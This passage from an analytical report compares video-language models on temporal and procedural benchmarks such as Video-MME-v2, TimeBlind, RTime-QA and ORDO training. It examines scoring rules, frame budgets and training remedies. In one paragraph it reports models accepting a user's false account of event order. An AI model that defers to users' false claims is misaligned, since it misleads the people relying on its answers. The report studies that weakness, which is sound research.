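The four questions about each video form a group, and the model gets one score per group. In a consistency group, the questions test one ability in different ways. One example on the project's web page, *Video-MME v2*, tests counting in a sports video. The questions cover the number of players in one frame, the kinds of action in a short clip, how often one action occurs across several clips, and the number of segments in the whole video. If *N* answers are right, the group scores (*N*/4)². A model that misses only the question about the repeated action scores 56%, compared with 75% under ordinary marking. Two correct answers score 25%, and one scores 6%.

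In a coherence group, the questions are meant to form a chain of reasoning, and only the correct answers before the first error count. MME-Benchmarks' *Video-MME-v2*, the dataset's description, gives an example with a ball hidden under one of seven shells, which a host rearranges twice:

| Question | Right answer | A model's answer | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a ball under any shell? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
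| 2. Where is it at the end? | Fourth shell | Fifth shell | Wrong |
| 3. Where was it after the first swap? | Fourth shell | Fourth shell | No |
| 4. Where was it at the start? | Third shell | Third shell | No |

The model has three right answers, but only the first counts, so it scores (1/4)², or 6%. The rule is meant to deny credit for lucky guesses that follow a mistake. But the questions in this group run backwards through the video, so the model in the table could have followed the ball from the start through the first swap and lost track of it only in the second. That would be sound reasoning with one late error. The model would have scored 56% if its one mistake had been on the fourth question.

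*Video-MME-v2*, a documentation page for the separate testing program EvalScope, gives question counts that work out to 519 consistency groups and 281 coherence groups. Guessing at random among eight options would score about 4% on the consistency groups and 1% on the coherence groups, or roughly 3% overall.

### What the group score adds

Gemini 3 Pro answers 66.1% of the questions correctly but has a group score of 49.4. (People score 90.7.) Fu and colleagues interpret the drop as inconsistency and use the ratio of the two numbers to measure how robust a model is. The ratio is 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model.

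Squaring produces such a drop even when errors fall at random. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score on a consistency group is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4. The table applies this formula to each model's accuracy over all questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted consistency score | Actual consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
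| Qwen3.5-397B, 512 frames | 55.9% | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The predictions are close, although accuracy on the consistency groups alone may differ somewhat from the overall figure. For these groups, the group score is almost the same measure as plain accuracy on a steeper scale, and a low ratio mostly reflects low accuracy. The group score is useful for discounting lucky guesses, but it makes gaps between strong models look wider. For example, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 10.5 points in accuracy and 12.4 in group score.

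### Unequal conditions in the main table

Fu and colleagues tested all the models themselves, which removes one source of disagreement. The models still received different inputs. These are some of their group scores:

| Model | Frames | With sound or subtitles | Frames only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1 per second | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 per second | 42.5 | 32.9 |
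| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 512 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 37.0 | 26.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64 | 36.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 64 | 30.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 512 | 28.1 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 64 | 14.2 | 10.9 |

"Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The table lists Qwen3.5-397B twice, 2 points ahead of GPT-5 with 512 frames and 6 points behind with 64. For a video of average length, 512 frames is one every 1.2 seconds and 64 is one every 10 seconds. GPT-5 got 50 frames, or one every 12 seconds, because its service limited how much it accepted. Qwen3.5-397B had ten times as many frames when it did about as well as GPT-5, so the table can't show which of the two is better at understanding video.

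Service limits also affected the Gemini models. Fu and colleagues had to compress the frames for each video to "60M", presumably 60 megabytes, which may have removed fine detail. Google's own users might get better results.

Sound makes as much difference as the frame budget. Gemini 3 Pro loses 11 points without it, which would put it below Qwen3.5-397B with subtitles. In the column of scores with sound, models that can process audio, such as Gemini, received the original soundtrack, while others received subtitles, which omit music, noises and tone of voice. This difference matters most at Level 1, where four of the seven question types involve audio. Gemini 3 Pro scores 64.0 on that level with sound and 43.2 without.

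Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher on Level 2 (45.4) than on Level 1, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and the 512-frame Qwen3.5-397B also score higher on Level 2. Fu and colleagues describe scores as falling from each level to the next and argue that errors in the lower levels carry over into the higher ones, but the fall from Level 1 to Level 2 seems to depend on the soundtrack, at least for the strongest models.

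Some smaller open models rely more heavily on subtitles than proprietary models do, but the best open model does not. Without subtitles, Qwen3.5-27B with 512 frames loses 38% of its score. The best open model loses 23%, the same share as Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 loses 29%.

The table also shows that the Qwen models improved little across versions when their input stayed the same. With 64 frames, subtitles and no written reasoning, the largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 score 22.1, 25.0 and 24.5. Most of the increase from these scores to 39.1 comes from reasoning before answering and from using more frames.

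### One benchmark, several scores

Comparisons are less reliable when the scores come from different papers. *WeMM-Video* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compares Tencent's new open models with existing ones. For the existing models, it uses official results where possible and the team's own runs otherwise, without marking which is which. Its Video-MME-v2 figures are close to Fu and colleagues' plain accuracies, so they are probably not group scores.

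These are accuracies on Video-MME-v2 without sound or subtitles, for models that appear in more than one paper:

| Model | Fu and colleagues | Another paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% (1 fps) | 55.6% (Tang and colleagues) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% (64 frames), 36.8% (512 frames) | 42.4% (Tang and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3% (64 frames) | 21.3% (64 frames, *MeSD*) |

The last figure comes from *MeSD* (2026), which proposes a training method and applies it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores differ by 4 points even though the model and the number of frames are the same. A lower baseline also makes the gain from a new method look larger. *MeSD*'s trained model reaches 28.4%, which is 7 points above its own baseline but only 3 above Fu and colleagues' figure.

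Prompts and default settings probably explain some of these differences. EvalScope's program prompts the model to think step by step and reports plain accuracy as the main result. It omits subtitles by default and includes at most 512 words of them when the user turns them on. A ten-minute video with steady speech contains perhaps 1,500 words, so a test described as including subtitles could be missing most of the dialogue. On Video-MME-v2 with sound, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy is 61% and its group score is 42.5, and someone could honestly report either as its score.

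The test videos may also have been in the models' training data. Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing recent videos and excluding famous films and the best-known videos of leading creators. More than 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% appeared after October 2025. This protects the results for models trained before early 2026, but less so for later models, because anyone can download all 800 videos and the answers to all 3,200 questions.

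Downloadable weights alone don't reveal what data a model was trained on. When a developer lists that data, as Cheng and colleagues did for VideoLLaMA 2, outsiders can more easily check whether it includes questions similar to a benchmark's. The VideoLLaMA 2 list includes NExT-QA, so a high score on that benchmark would partly reflect training on similar questions.

### Where the newest models stand

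As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published Video-MME-v2 scores for Gemini 4, GPT-6 or any Claude model. Some of these models do not accept video directly.

The most recent broad comparison is Tang and colleagues', from November 2026. They call their model a rival to leading proprietary systems, but the systems in the comparison are smaller and cheaper ones, including Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Seed2.0-Mini. The table gives some of their results without sound, in percent:

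| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash (proprietary) | Seed2.0-Mini (proprietary) | Qwen3.6-35B (open) | WeMM-Video-35B, thinking (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBlind | 77.9 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| TOMATO | 45.9 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 52.5 |
| TempCompass | 88.1 | 85.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| Video-MME | 86.4 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| LVBench | 73.8 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
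| Video-Index | 58.8 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

On the first three benchmarks, which use short clips and focus on time, neither open nor proprietary models are consistently ahead. Both open models beat Gemini 3 Flash on TOMATO and trail it on TempCompass. The TimeBlind figures presumably measure accuracy on single answers, where chance is 50%, rather than the stricter instance accuracy. They are well above the 66.9% that Li and colleagues measured for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B at 1 fps. Tang and colleagues may have used more frames, which also raises scores on TimeBlind.

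Gemini 3 Flash leads the two open models by about 10 points on Video-MME-v2 and about 20 on Video-Index. Video length is unlikely to fully explain these gaps, because its lead on LVBench, a test of long videos, is only about 2 points. Seed2.0-Mini, also proprietary, scores well below both open models on LVBench and within a point of them on the other two benchmarks.

The strongest open model is probably Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Qwen released on 12 August 2026. Its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so few users can run it themselves. It has the highest Video-MME score in the earlier table, 90.4%, but this is weak evidence of its rank because the benchmark no longer separates strong models.

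### What remains under equal conditions

The frames-only results from Fu and colleagues give the fairest comparison on Video-MME-v2. One team ran the tests, no model received sound or subtitles, and Qwen3.5-397B received 512 frames, close to the 620 or so that Gemini 3 Pro would get from an average video at 1 fps. Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen3.5-397B by 38.2 to 30.3. With 800 groups, the standard error of a score is at most 1.8 points, so the 8-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Compressed frames would, if anything, have lowered Gemini's score.

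That lead extends beyond questions about time, at 7.8 points on Level 1, 8.9 on Level 2 and 7.3 on Level 3. Gemini 3 Pro seems to be better at video questions in general, including those about static content.

Other proprietary models have no such clear advantage. Gemini 3 Flash is less than 3 points ahead of Qwen3.5-397B on frames alone, and less than 1 point ahead on Level 2. The comparison between GPT-5 and open models depends on whether Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, counts as open. Fu and colleagues place it among commercial models in their table but call it open-source in their introduction, and Codesota also lists it as open. With 64 frames to GPT-5's 50, Kimi-K2.5 scores 27.3 on frames alone, close to GPT-5's 26.4, while Qwen3.5-397B scores only 20.7 with 64 frames.

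The gap is larger on RTime-QA, which tests models on forward and reversed videos. Four proprietary models had paired accuracies above 90%, while Qwen3.8-27B had 67%. This is the best recent evidence that proprietary models are better at judging temporal order. But Qwen3.8-27B has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so the result does not show how far the best open model trails.

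## Do more frames, longer reasoning or special training close the gap?

A model may do badly on a temporal test because it received too few frames, is too small, or reasoned too briefly. Testers can check each possibility by changing one factor and rerunning the test, but a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model uses temporal information better. Training, for example, can change which answers a model tends to guess. If a remedy improves the use of frame order, accuracy should rise when the frames are in order and stay about the same when they are shuffled. TimeBlind uses paired videos with opposite answers, so better guessing or object recognition could hardly raise instance accuracy.

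### Higher frame rates

Li and colleagues ran four models on TimeBlind at three frame rates. An average video yields about 8 frames at 1 fps, 42 at 5 fps and 85 at 10 fps. The table gives instance accuracy:

| Model | 1 fps | 5 fps | 10 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

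All four models did best at 5 fps, but some of the differences are small. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that TimeBlind's 600 instances use only 280 different pairs of videos, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. GPT-5's drop between 5 and 10 fps and all the changes in Molmo2's score could be due to chance. The rises and falls of 6 to 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL are probably real.

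Li and colleagues also tested models with fixed numbers of frames. InternVL 3.5, an open model with 38 billion parameters, improved from 20.3% with 8 frames to 25.2% with 32. GPT-5 scored 49.2% with 8, 50.8% with 16 and 48.3% with 32.

Li and colleagues do not identify why denser sampling hurts these models even though it adds information, but several reasons are plausible. The models may have learned mostly from videos sampled at 1 or 2 fps. Neighbouring frames also differ less at higher rates. If a hand crosses a 640-pixel picture in two seconds, it moves 320 pixels between frames at 1 fps but only 32 at 10 fps, the width of two of the 16-pixel squares that some encoders use. The model then has to add up many small shifts instead of comparing two clearly different positions. A service may also shrink the frames when it receives more of them. Exceeding the context window is an unlikely cause,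 because 85 frames at 70 tokens each come to only about 6,000 tokens.

The sampling rate explains part of the gap, since Gemini 3 Pro trails people by 50 points at 1 fps and by 42 at 5 fps. Li and colleagues report the same human score at every rate, presumably because people watched the original videos, so some of the remaining 42 points may also come from sampling. Showing people the same sampled frames as the model would make the comparison fairer.

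### Choosing what to watch

A model could avoid the trade-off by skimming most of a video and looking closely at the decisive second. Gemini's agentic video mode, which Doshi and Lučić announced in September 2026, works this way. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) gives the results from Google's charts for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Test | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, agentic | Tokens per question, fixed rate | Tokens per question, agentic |
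|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 73.7% | 79.0% | 80,900 | 33,600 |
| LVBench | 85.1% | 88.6% | 300,300 | 36,000 |
| 1H-VideoQA | 87.5% | 88.5% | 397,600 | 47,700 |

The advertised 7% improvement is the relative gain on Minerva, a test of complex reasoning, and equals 5.3 percentage points. The 88% reduction in tokens comes from the two long-video tests, where accuracy improved less.

None of the three tests isolates temporal reasoning. The fixed-rate runs used 1 fps and low resolution, so the agentic mode may have helped by finding the right scene, sampling it at a better moment or following a movement. Doshi and Lučić list counting repeated movements and finding split-second events among the mode's uses, but Google's charts include no separate scores for either. So far, the results are evidence of better search through long videos. Minimal pairs would be a suitable next test because they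 are scored only on the answers, whichever frames the model loads.

### Larger models

At 1 fps, Qwen3-VL's instance accuracy on TimeBlind rises from 19.7% with 8 billion parameters to 22.5% with 30 billion and 25.8% with 235 billion. Molmo2 reaches 31.2% with only 8 billion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that design, training data and training procedure can matter more than size.

Size makes more difference on RTime-QA, the benchmark of forward and reversed videos, than on TimeBlind. Liu and colleagues measured a paired accuracy of 43.1% for Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and 59.8% with 27 billion. Molmo2-8B also loses its advantage on RTime-QA, scoring 28.8% compared with 33.0% and 34.9% for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. RTime-QA tests the order of steps, whereas a third of TimeBlind tests attributes such as speed, force and duration. Larger models may therefore be better at following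 a sequence without being much better at judging how something moves.

### Longer reasoning

Li and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning on 180 randomly chosen TimeBlind instances (30% of the benchmark). With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B went from 46 correct instances to 65 (25.6% to 36.1%), and Qwen3-VL-8B from 35 to 50 (19.4% to 27.8%). GPT-5 gained only six, from 84 to 90 (46.7% to 50.0%), which could be chance.

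The Qwen gains are hard to explain without some use of temporal evidence, since wording and static content don't help on TimeBlind. Luan and colleagues found a similar benefit for Qwen3.5-9B, which gained 6.8 points on TOMATO and 5.7 on TVBench but lost 2.6 on MotionBench, a test of fine movements. Its answers averaged between 1,900 and 4,800 tokens, instead of three or four.

*Video-MME-v2* reports that thinking modes raise scores when models get subtitles, but sometimes lower them when models have only the pictures. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on language. Subtitles supply facts already in words, which a model can combine as it reasons, but longer reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to extract from the pictures.

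Written reasoning can also hurt accuracy on tasks that need precise times. *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen3-VL-4B finds when events happen in a video. On Charades-STA, a set of household activity videos, written reasoning reduced the average overlap between the model's answer and the correct interval from 41.9% to 34.5%. On two similar tests, it changed the overlap by less than a percentage point.

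### Training questions that require frame order

Training data often allow a model to learn the right answers without using order. Suppose that in a set of training clips, objects that speed up always appear in shorter clips than objects that slow down. A model can then tell the two apart by counting frames. Luan and colleagues designed ORDO, a training method released in November 2026, to rule out such shortcuts. For two competing answers A and B, they require that

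P(unordered frames | question, A) = P(unordered frames | question, B).

If this holds, the unordered frames are equally likely under either answer, so a model that ignores order can do no better than always giving the more common answer.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to reverse a video. Suppose a ball speeds up as it rolls from left to right, and five frames show it at 0, 16, 38, 66 and 100 centimetres. Played backwards, the same frames show a ball slowing down as it rolls from right to left, covering 34, 28, 22 and 16 centimetres between frames. The ball can speed up or slow down in either direction, so a model can't get the answer from the positions or the direction alone.

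The condition holds only approximately for answers that have no reversed partner. For questions about how many times an object moves back and forth, Luan and colleagues keep the distance and the clip length independent of the count. The unordered frames then show nearly the same spread of positions for three cycles as for nine.

Luan and colleagues generated 4,000 clips of simple moving objects and pictures, covering changes of speed, direction, repetition and the order in which objects start to move. Training changed only a small set of parameters added to the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. They also trained the models to keep giving their original answers to 2,140 questions about real videos. As a control, they repeated the training with the frames of every generated clip shuffled.

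The table shows the change in accuracy on four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | TOMATO | TVBench | MotionBench | TempCompass | Mean | Mean after shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +21.7 | +5.6 | −2.3 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.4 | +6.9 | −3.1 | +4.7 | +7.0 | +0.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | +17.3 | +3.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +5.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +13.8 | +4.2 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +4.9 | −0.8 |

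Most of the improvement is on TOMATO, and without it the mean gain is only 1 to 3 points. Luan and colleagues chose the kinds of motion with these four benchmarks in mind, so some of the gain reflects practice on similar questions. Qwen3.5-9B improved by 53 points on TOMATO's questions about speed and frequency, but by only 24 when its training left out changes of speed.

TimeBlind and Vinoground are a better check because they were not used in the design. On TimeBlind, instance accuracy rose from 25.0% to 42.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 20.2% to 33.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On Vinoground, the share of pairs for which the model chose the right caption for both videos rose by about 15 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 10 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The trained Qwen3.5-9B comes close to GPT-5's 46.3% on TimeBlind, although it received two frames per second and GPT-5 received only one.

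To find out how much the strict condition matters, Luan and colleagues compared several versions of the training. In one, the questions were about static content, such as the number of balls. In another, they deliberately let some answers show in the unordered frames. These are the changes in points:

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B, four-benchmark mean | Qwen3.5-9B, TimeBlind | Qwen3-VL-8B, four-benchmark mean | Qwen3-VL-8B, TimeBlind |
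|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled frames | +0.8 | −1.7 | −0.8 | +2.3 |
| Static questions | +1.9 | +6.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Some shortcuts | +5.7 | +15.6 | +4.4 | +12.1 |
| ORDO | +7.6 | +17.7 | +4.9 | +13.1 |

Training on questions that depend on order clearly works better than training on static ones. The evidence for removing every shortcut is weaker, because ORDO's lead on TimeBlind over the version with some shortcuts is small enough to be due to chance. The lead is probably small because many of the questions in that version still depended on order.

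### Do the trained models read more from the video?

Luan and colleagues tested the models again with the frames of TOMATO's videos shuffled or reversed:

| Model | In order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after ORDO | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after ORDO | 48.6% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The order-gain grew from 9 points to 29 for Qwen3.5-9B and to 24 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Scores on shuffled frames hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement depends on the order of the frames.

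Both models also did better on reversed videos after training. For 457 of the questions, reversing the video turns one answer into another, such as "accelerating" into "decelerating". As in Rahman's reversal experiment, a model that follows the frames should choose the answer that fits the reversed event. Qwen3.5-9B did so for 19.9% of these questions before training and 54.5% after it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share rose from 25.8% to 47.3%.

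The shuffled-frame control shows how a score can rise without such a change. The control raised Qwen3.5-9B's TOMATO score by 4.3 points. On the 210 questions about speed and frequency, the original model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" only 9% of the time. After either kind of training, it gave one of these answers about two-thirds of the time. When they gave these answers, the ORDO version was right 96% of the time and the control 55%, little better than chance. The control had learned that these answers were common but could barely tell acceleration from deceleration.

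To see what the models had computed internally, Luan and colleagues also trained probes on vectors from different layers to tell acceleration from deceleration in 164 clips. In the original Qwen3.5-9B, a probe on the video tokens was right 84% of the time, but the model itself was right only 52% of the time when choosing between the two answers. After the model's training, the probe was right 87% of the time and the model 90%. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern. Before training, both models had received enough information and had largely encoded the change of speed, but did not use it in their answers.

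For Molmo2-8B, by contrast, a probe on the video tokens reached at most 61% before training and 86% afterwards. Training seems to have taught the model to compute something it had not previously represented in a form the probe could read. The image encoder stayed the same, so the frames reaching the language model had not changed.

With 164 clips, each probe result is uncertain by about 7 points. A probe also shows what information is present, which may not be what the model uses. When Luan and colleagues removed the vector directions that the probes had used, the models' choices barely changed, so the models must also carry the information in some other form.

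ORDO is the best evidence so far that training can change what information a model uses from a video. But after training, accuracy at counting repeated movements on MotionBench fell by 4 to 9 points. Shuffled training caused a similar loss, so learning about order was probably not the cause.

### Training on reversed videos

Liu and colleagues trained models on real videos of the kind used in RTime-QA. They built 8,966 questions from separate videos with the same templates, and compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the correct option directly, without reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. The table gives paired accuracy on RTime-QA:

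| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.1% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.9% | 57.5% | 40.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.6% | 51.3% | 38.2% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than Qwen3.8-27B (66.8%), a newer model three times its size that was not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models that answered directly also did better than the same models had done with reasoning before fine-tuning, so these questions don't require long reasoning.

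Much of this gain may be specific to the test, where fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 27 points. On Vinoground, where the model matches captions to videos, its text score rose from 71.2% to 77.0% after fine-tuning and to 75.0% after reinforcement learning. On TVBench, fine-tuning left the average score at about 66%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 70.3%. Liu and colleagues ran each kind of training once and checked transfer for only this model, so the evidence for a general improvement is modest.

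Adding reversed videos to the training data made no visible difference. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 40.8% after reinforcement learning on videos in both directions and 41.7% after the same training on forward videos alone. This seems at odds with ORDO, which gains from making static shortcuts useless. But reinforcement learning improved the model by only about 6 points in both cases, so a difference between them would be hard to see.

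### Simple shapes and longer explanations

Jiang and colleagues generated training videos with code, so the correct answers were known exactly. Some videos show shapes moving, turning or colliding, while others require the model to track hidden objects as they change places. Their method, SynRL, first trains the model on about 7,700 examples with written reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 33.2% to 38.1% on TOMATO, from 43.4% to 47.6% on Vinoground and from 54.0% to 54.7% on TVBench.

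The quality of the explanations mattered more than their number. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 165,000 examples from Video-R1, an earlier project, the model's TOMATO score fell from 32.1% to 28.2%. Another model had written that material, and they found false descriptions of movement in it. Training on their own 7,700 examples instead raised the score from 32.1% to 34.2%.

The skills also carried over to a different kind of answer. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to give the start and end of an event in real videos, its average overlap with the correct interval rose after training from 41.9% to 47.0% on Charades-STA and from 20.9% to 28.9% on RexTime. The model therefore probably learned more than how to handle multiple-choice questions. However, the training explanations mention exact times, so it may have become better at reporting times as well as at following events.

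Luan and colleagues found shortcuts in these videos too. A classifier that was not given the frame order identified acceleration in SynRL's clips 81% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common answer. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 SynRL clips with their own method, and its mean score on the four benchmarks rose by 2.4 points, compared with 7.9 for ORDO in a matching run. Their shuffled-frame control suggests that the small gain from SynRL did depend on frame order, so the shortcuts may have limited what the model learned without accounting for the gain.

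### Can the remedies be combined?

The gains from more frames and special training can overlap. In *The Shape of Time*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce similar internal vectors for two correctly ordered versions of a video and different ones for a reordered version. With 8 frames per video, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's text score on Vinoground from 50.0% to 57.2%. With 32 frames, the model scored 59.2% without the extra training and 60.4% with it, so the added frames alone gave most of the improvement. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B still gained 6.4 points from the training with 32 frames.

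ORDO's advantage holds up better with longer reasoning. With reasoning turned on for both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, the ORDO-trained version still led the original by an average of 6.5 points across the four benchmarks. Outside researchers cannot run the same experiment on the leading proprietary models because it requires changing the models' parameters.

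## Why is understanding of procedures hard to measure?

Most of the tests described so far concern a single event or the order of a few events. To follow someone cooking a meal or assembling a toy, a viewer has to name each step, put the steps in order, keep track of what has happened to the objects, notice omissions and mistakes, and work out what should come next. A model can use general knowledge in place of some of these abilities, and many questions about procedures have more than one right answer.

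### Making tea in four steps

Suppose the instructions for making tea are:

1. Boil the water.
2. Put a tea bag in the cup.
3. Pour the water into the cup.
4. Take the bag out.

A person films the whole activity and puts questions to a model:

| Ability | Question | Difficulty for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a step | What am I doing now? | One frame of a tilted kettle may be enough |
| Ordering steps | Did the bag go in before the water? | The instructions already give the usual order |
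| Tracking objects | Is the bag still in the cup? | Dark tea can hide the bag, so the answer may depend on earlier frames |
| Noticing a mistake or omission | Did I forget anything? | "No" is usually the right answer |
| Planning | What should I do next? | Two steps may be equally good |

A model that has learned how people usually make tea can answer the ordering question without using the video. If nine out of ten films follow the instructions, such a model can get 90% of these questions right without any video input. Only the tenth film tests whether the model uses the video. If the person in that film takes the bag out before pouring the water, the correct answer to "What happened last?" is pouring the water, but a model that relies on the usual order will answer that it was taking the bag out.

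The planning question has a different problem, which is that it has more than one right answer. The person must boil the water and put the bag in the cup before pouring, and take the bag out last, but can do the first two steps in either order. Two of the 24 possible orders are therefore valid. If the official answer to "What should I do first?" is "boil the water", a model that suggests putting the bag in the cup is marked wrong even though its advice is sound. Some people also add the bag after pouring the water, and a tester who accepts this has three valid orders.

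### When the film departs from the script

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) altered videos so that the expected answer would be wrong. In one test, they cut cooking videos into segments and rearranged them, then asked about the first action, the last action or the whole order. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. People got 94.9% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.1%, but GPT-5-nano got 24.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 16.0%.

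One of the three wrong options was always the answer that fits the original video, so random errors would fall on it a third of the time. Across this test and two variants, one with blank videos and one with unrelated videos, each model chose that option in 56% to 70% of its errors, compared with 2.6% for people. In the blank variant, the correct option meant "cannot determine". People always chose it, while GPT-5-nano chose it 57% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% of the time.

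Another test checked whether models can detect faults in a video. The temporal faults included five seconds of shuffled frames, a cut of eight to ten seconds, and scenes mixed in from another video. The spatial faults were a colour tint, an inserted object such as a bus, and visual noise. Each model was asked to describe the video, then whether it contained any anomalies, and then a question that named the kinds of fault to look for. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies and gave credit even for partial detection.

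The table shows these results, along with those of a test on 100 first-person clips from which Sethuraman and colleagues had removed an action:

| Viewer | Spatial faults noticed | Temporal faults noticed | Removed action: chose the right sequence | Removed action: described only what was visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 97% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3% | 30.6% | 70% | 38% |
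| GPT-5-nano | 78.8% | 9.3% | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2% | 2.8% | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 2.9% | 32% | 18% |

People noticed temporal faults slightly more easily than spatial ones, but every model did much worse on the temporal ones. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its score on spatial faults by 37 points but did not improve its score on temporal faults.

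Frame sampling may explain part of this contrast. At 30 fps, five seconds contain 150 frames, and a person watching them in random order sees a violent flicker. The open models received 64 frames per video, so they got a much weaker signal, about eleven stills from the five shuffled seconds of a 30-second video. Cuts are also normal in edited video, so a model may not classify one as an error. These explanations apply less to reversed videos. In one reversed video, a candle grows back as it burns, but the model described it as melting.

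When models described clips with a removed action, the judge rejected any description that added something to the reference summary, including an inferred cause or outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 62 of the 100 clips, but some of those descriptions may have failed for adding something other than the removed action.

Sethuraman and colleagues also looked for where one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, loses information about whether a video runs forward or backward. A probe could tell forward clips from reversed ones 73% of the time from the image encoder's output and 68% at layer 9 of the language model, but only 51% to 53% at layers 18 and 26. They conclude that learned expectations override what the encoder picked up. But the later probes used only the last video token and could detect only information in a simple form, so information about direction might survive elsewhere in the model.

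A user can supply a false expectation too, for example by asking, "I've already put the bag in, haven't I?" In another test, the user claimed to be a video expert and described the events in the wrong order. People rejected 96% of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%, GPT-5-nano 44% and Qwen3-VL-235B 41%. Random answers would reject half. Because the test had no matching true claims, the low scores could come from deference to the user or from a general tendency to answer yes.

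All twelve models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The newer proprietary models tested on RTime-QA follow direction far better, but they still make many errors on its hardest reversed videos.

### Finding the steps between two pictures

Planning is easier to score if the model chooses among fixed plans. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests of this kind, each with four options. In the world-modelling test, the model sees pictures from before and after an action and picks the video clip of the action that explains the change. In the procedural-planning test, three to ten actions lie between the pictures. Every option contains the same clips in a different order, and the model picks the right order.

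In one example of the first task, the first picture shows a steak held over a grill and the second shows it lying on the grill. The clips to choose from show someone flipping a steak, pouring sauce on it, placing it on a grill and seasoning it. The answer is flipping because the bone faces the viewer in the first picture and the back of the grill in the second, although placing seems the obvious choice.

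If the clips came from the same video as the pictures, a model could match the setting, such as a kitchen, instead of the action. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the correct clip with an "action equivalent", which shows the same action in another place or from another angle. They also took the wrong clips from the same setting as the equivalent, so that the right one would not stand out. In the planning test, the wrong plans contain the same steps as the right one in a different order, so a model can't choose correctly just by recognising which steps belong to the activity.

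| Model | World modelling | Procedural planning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o, from captions | 52.0% | 33.7% |
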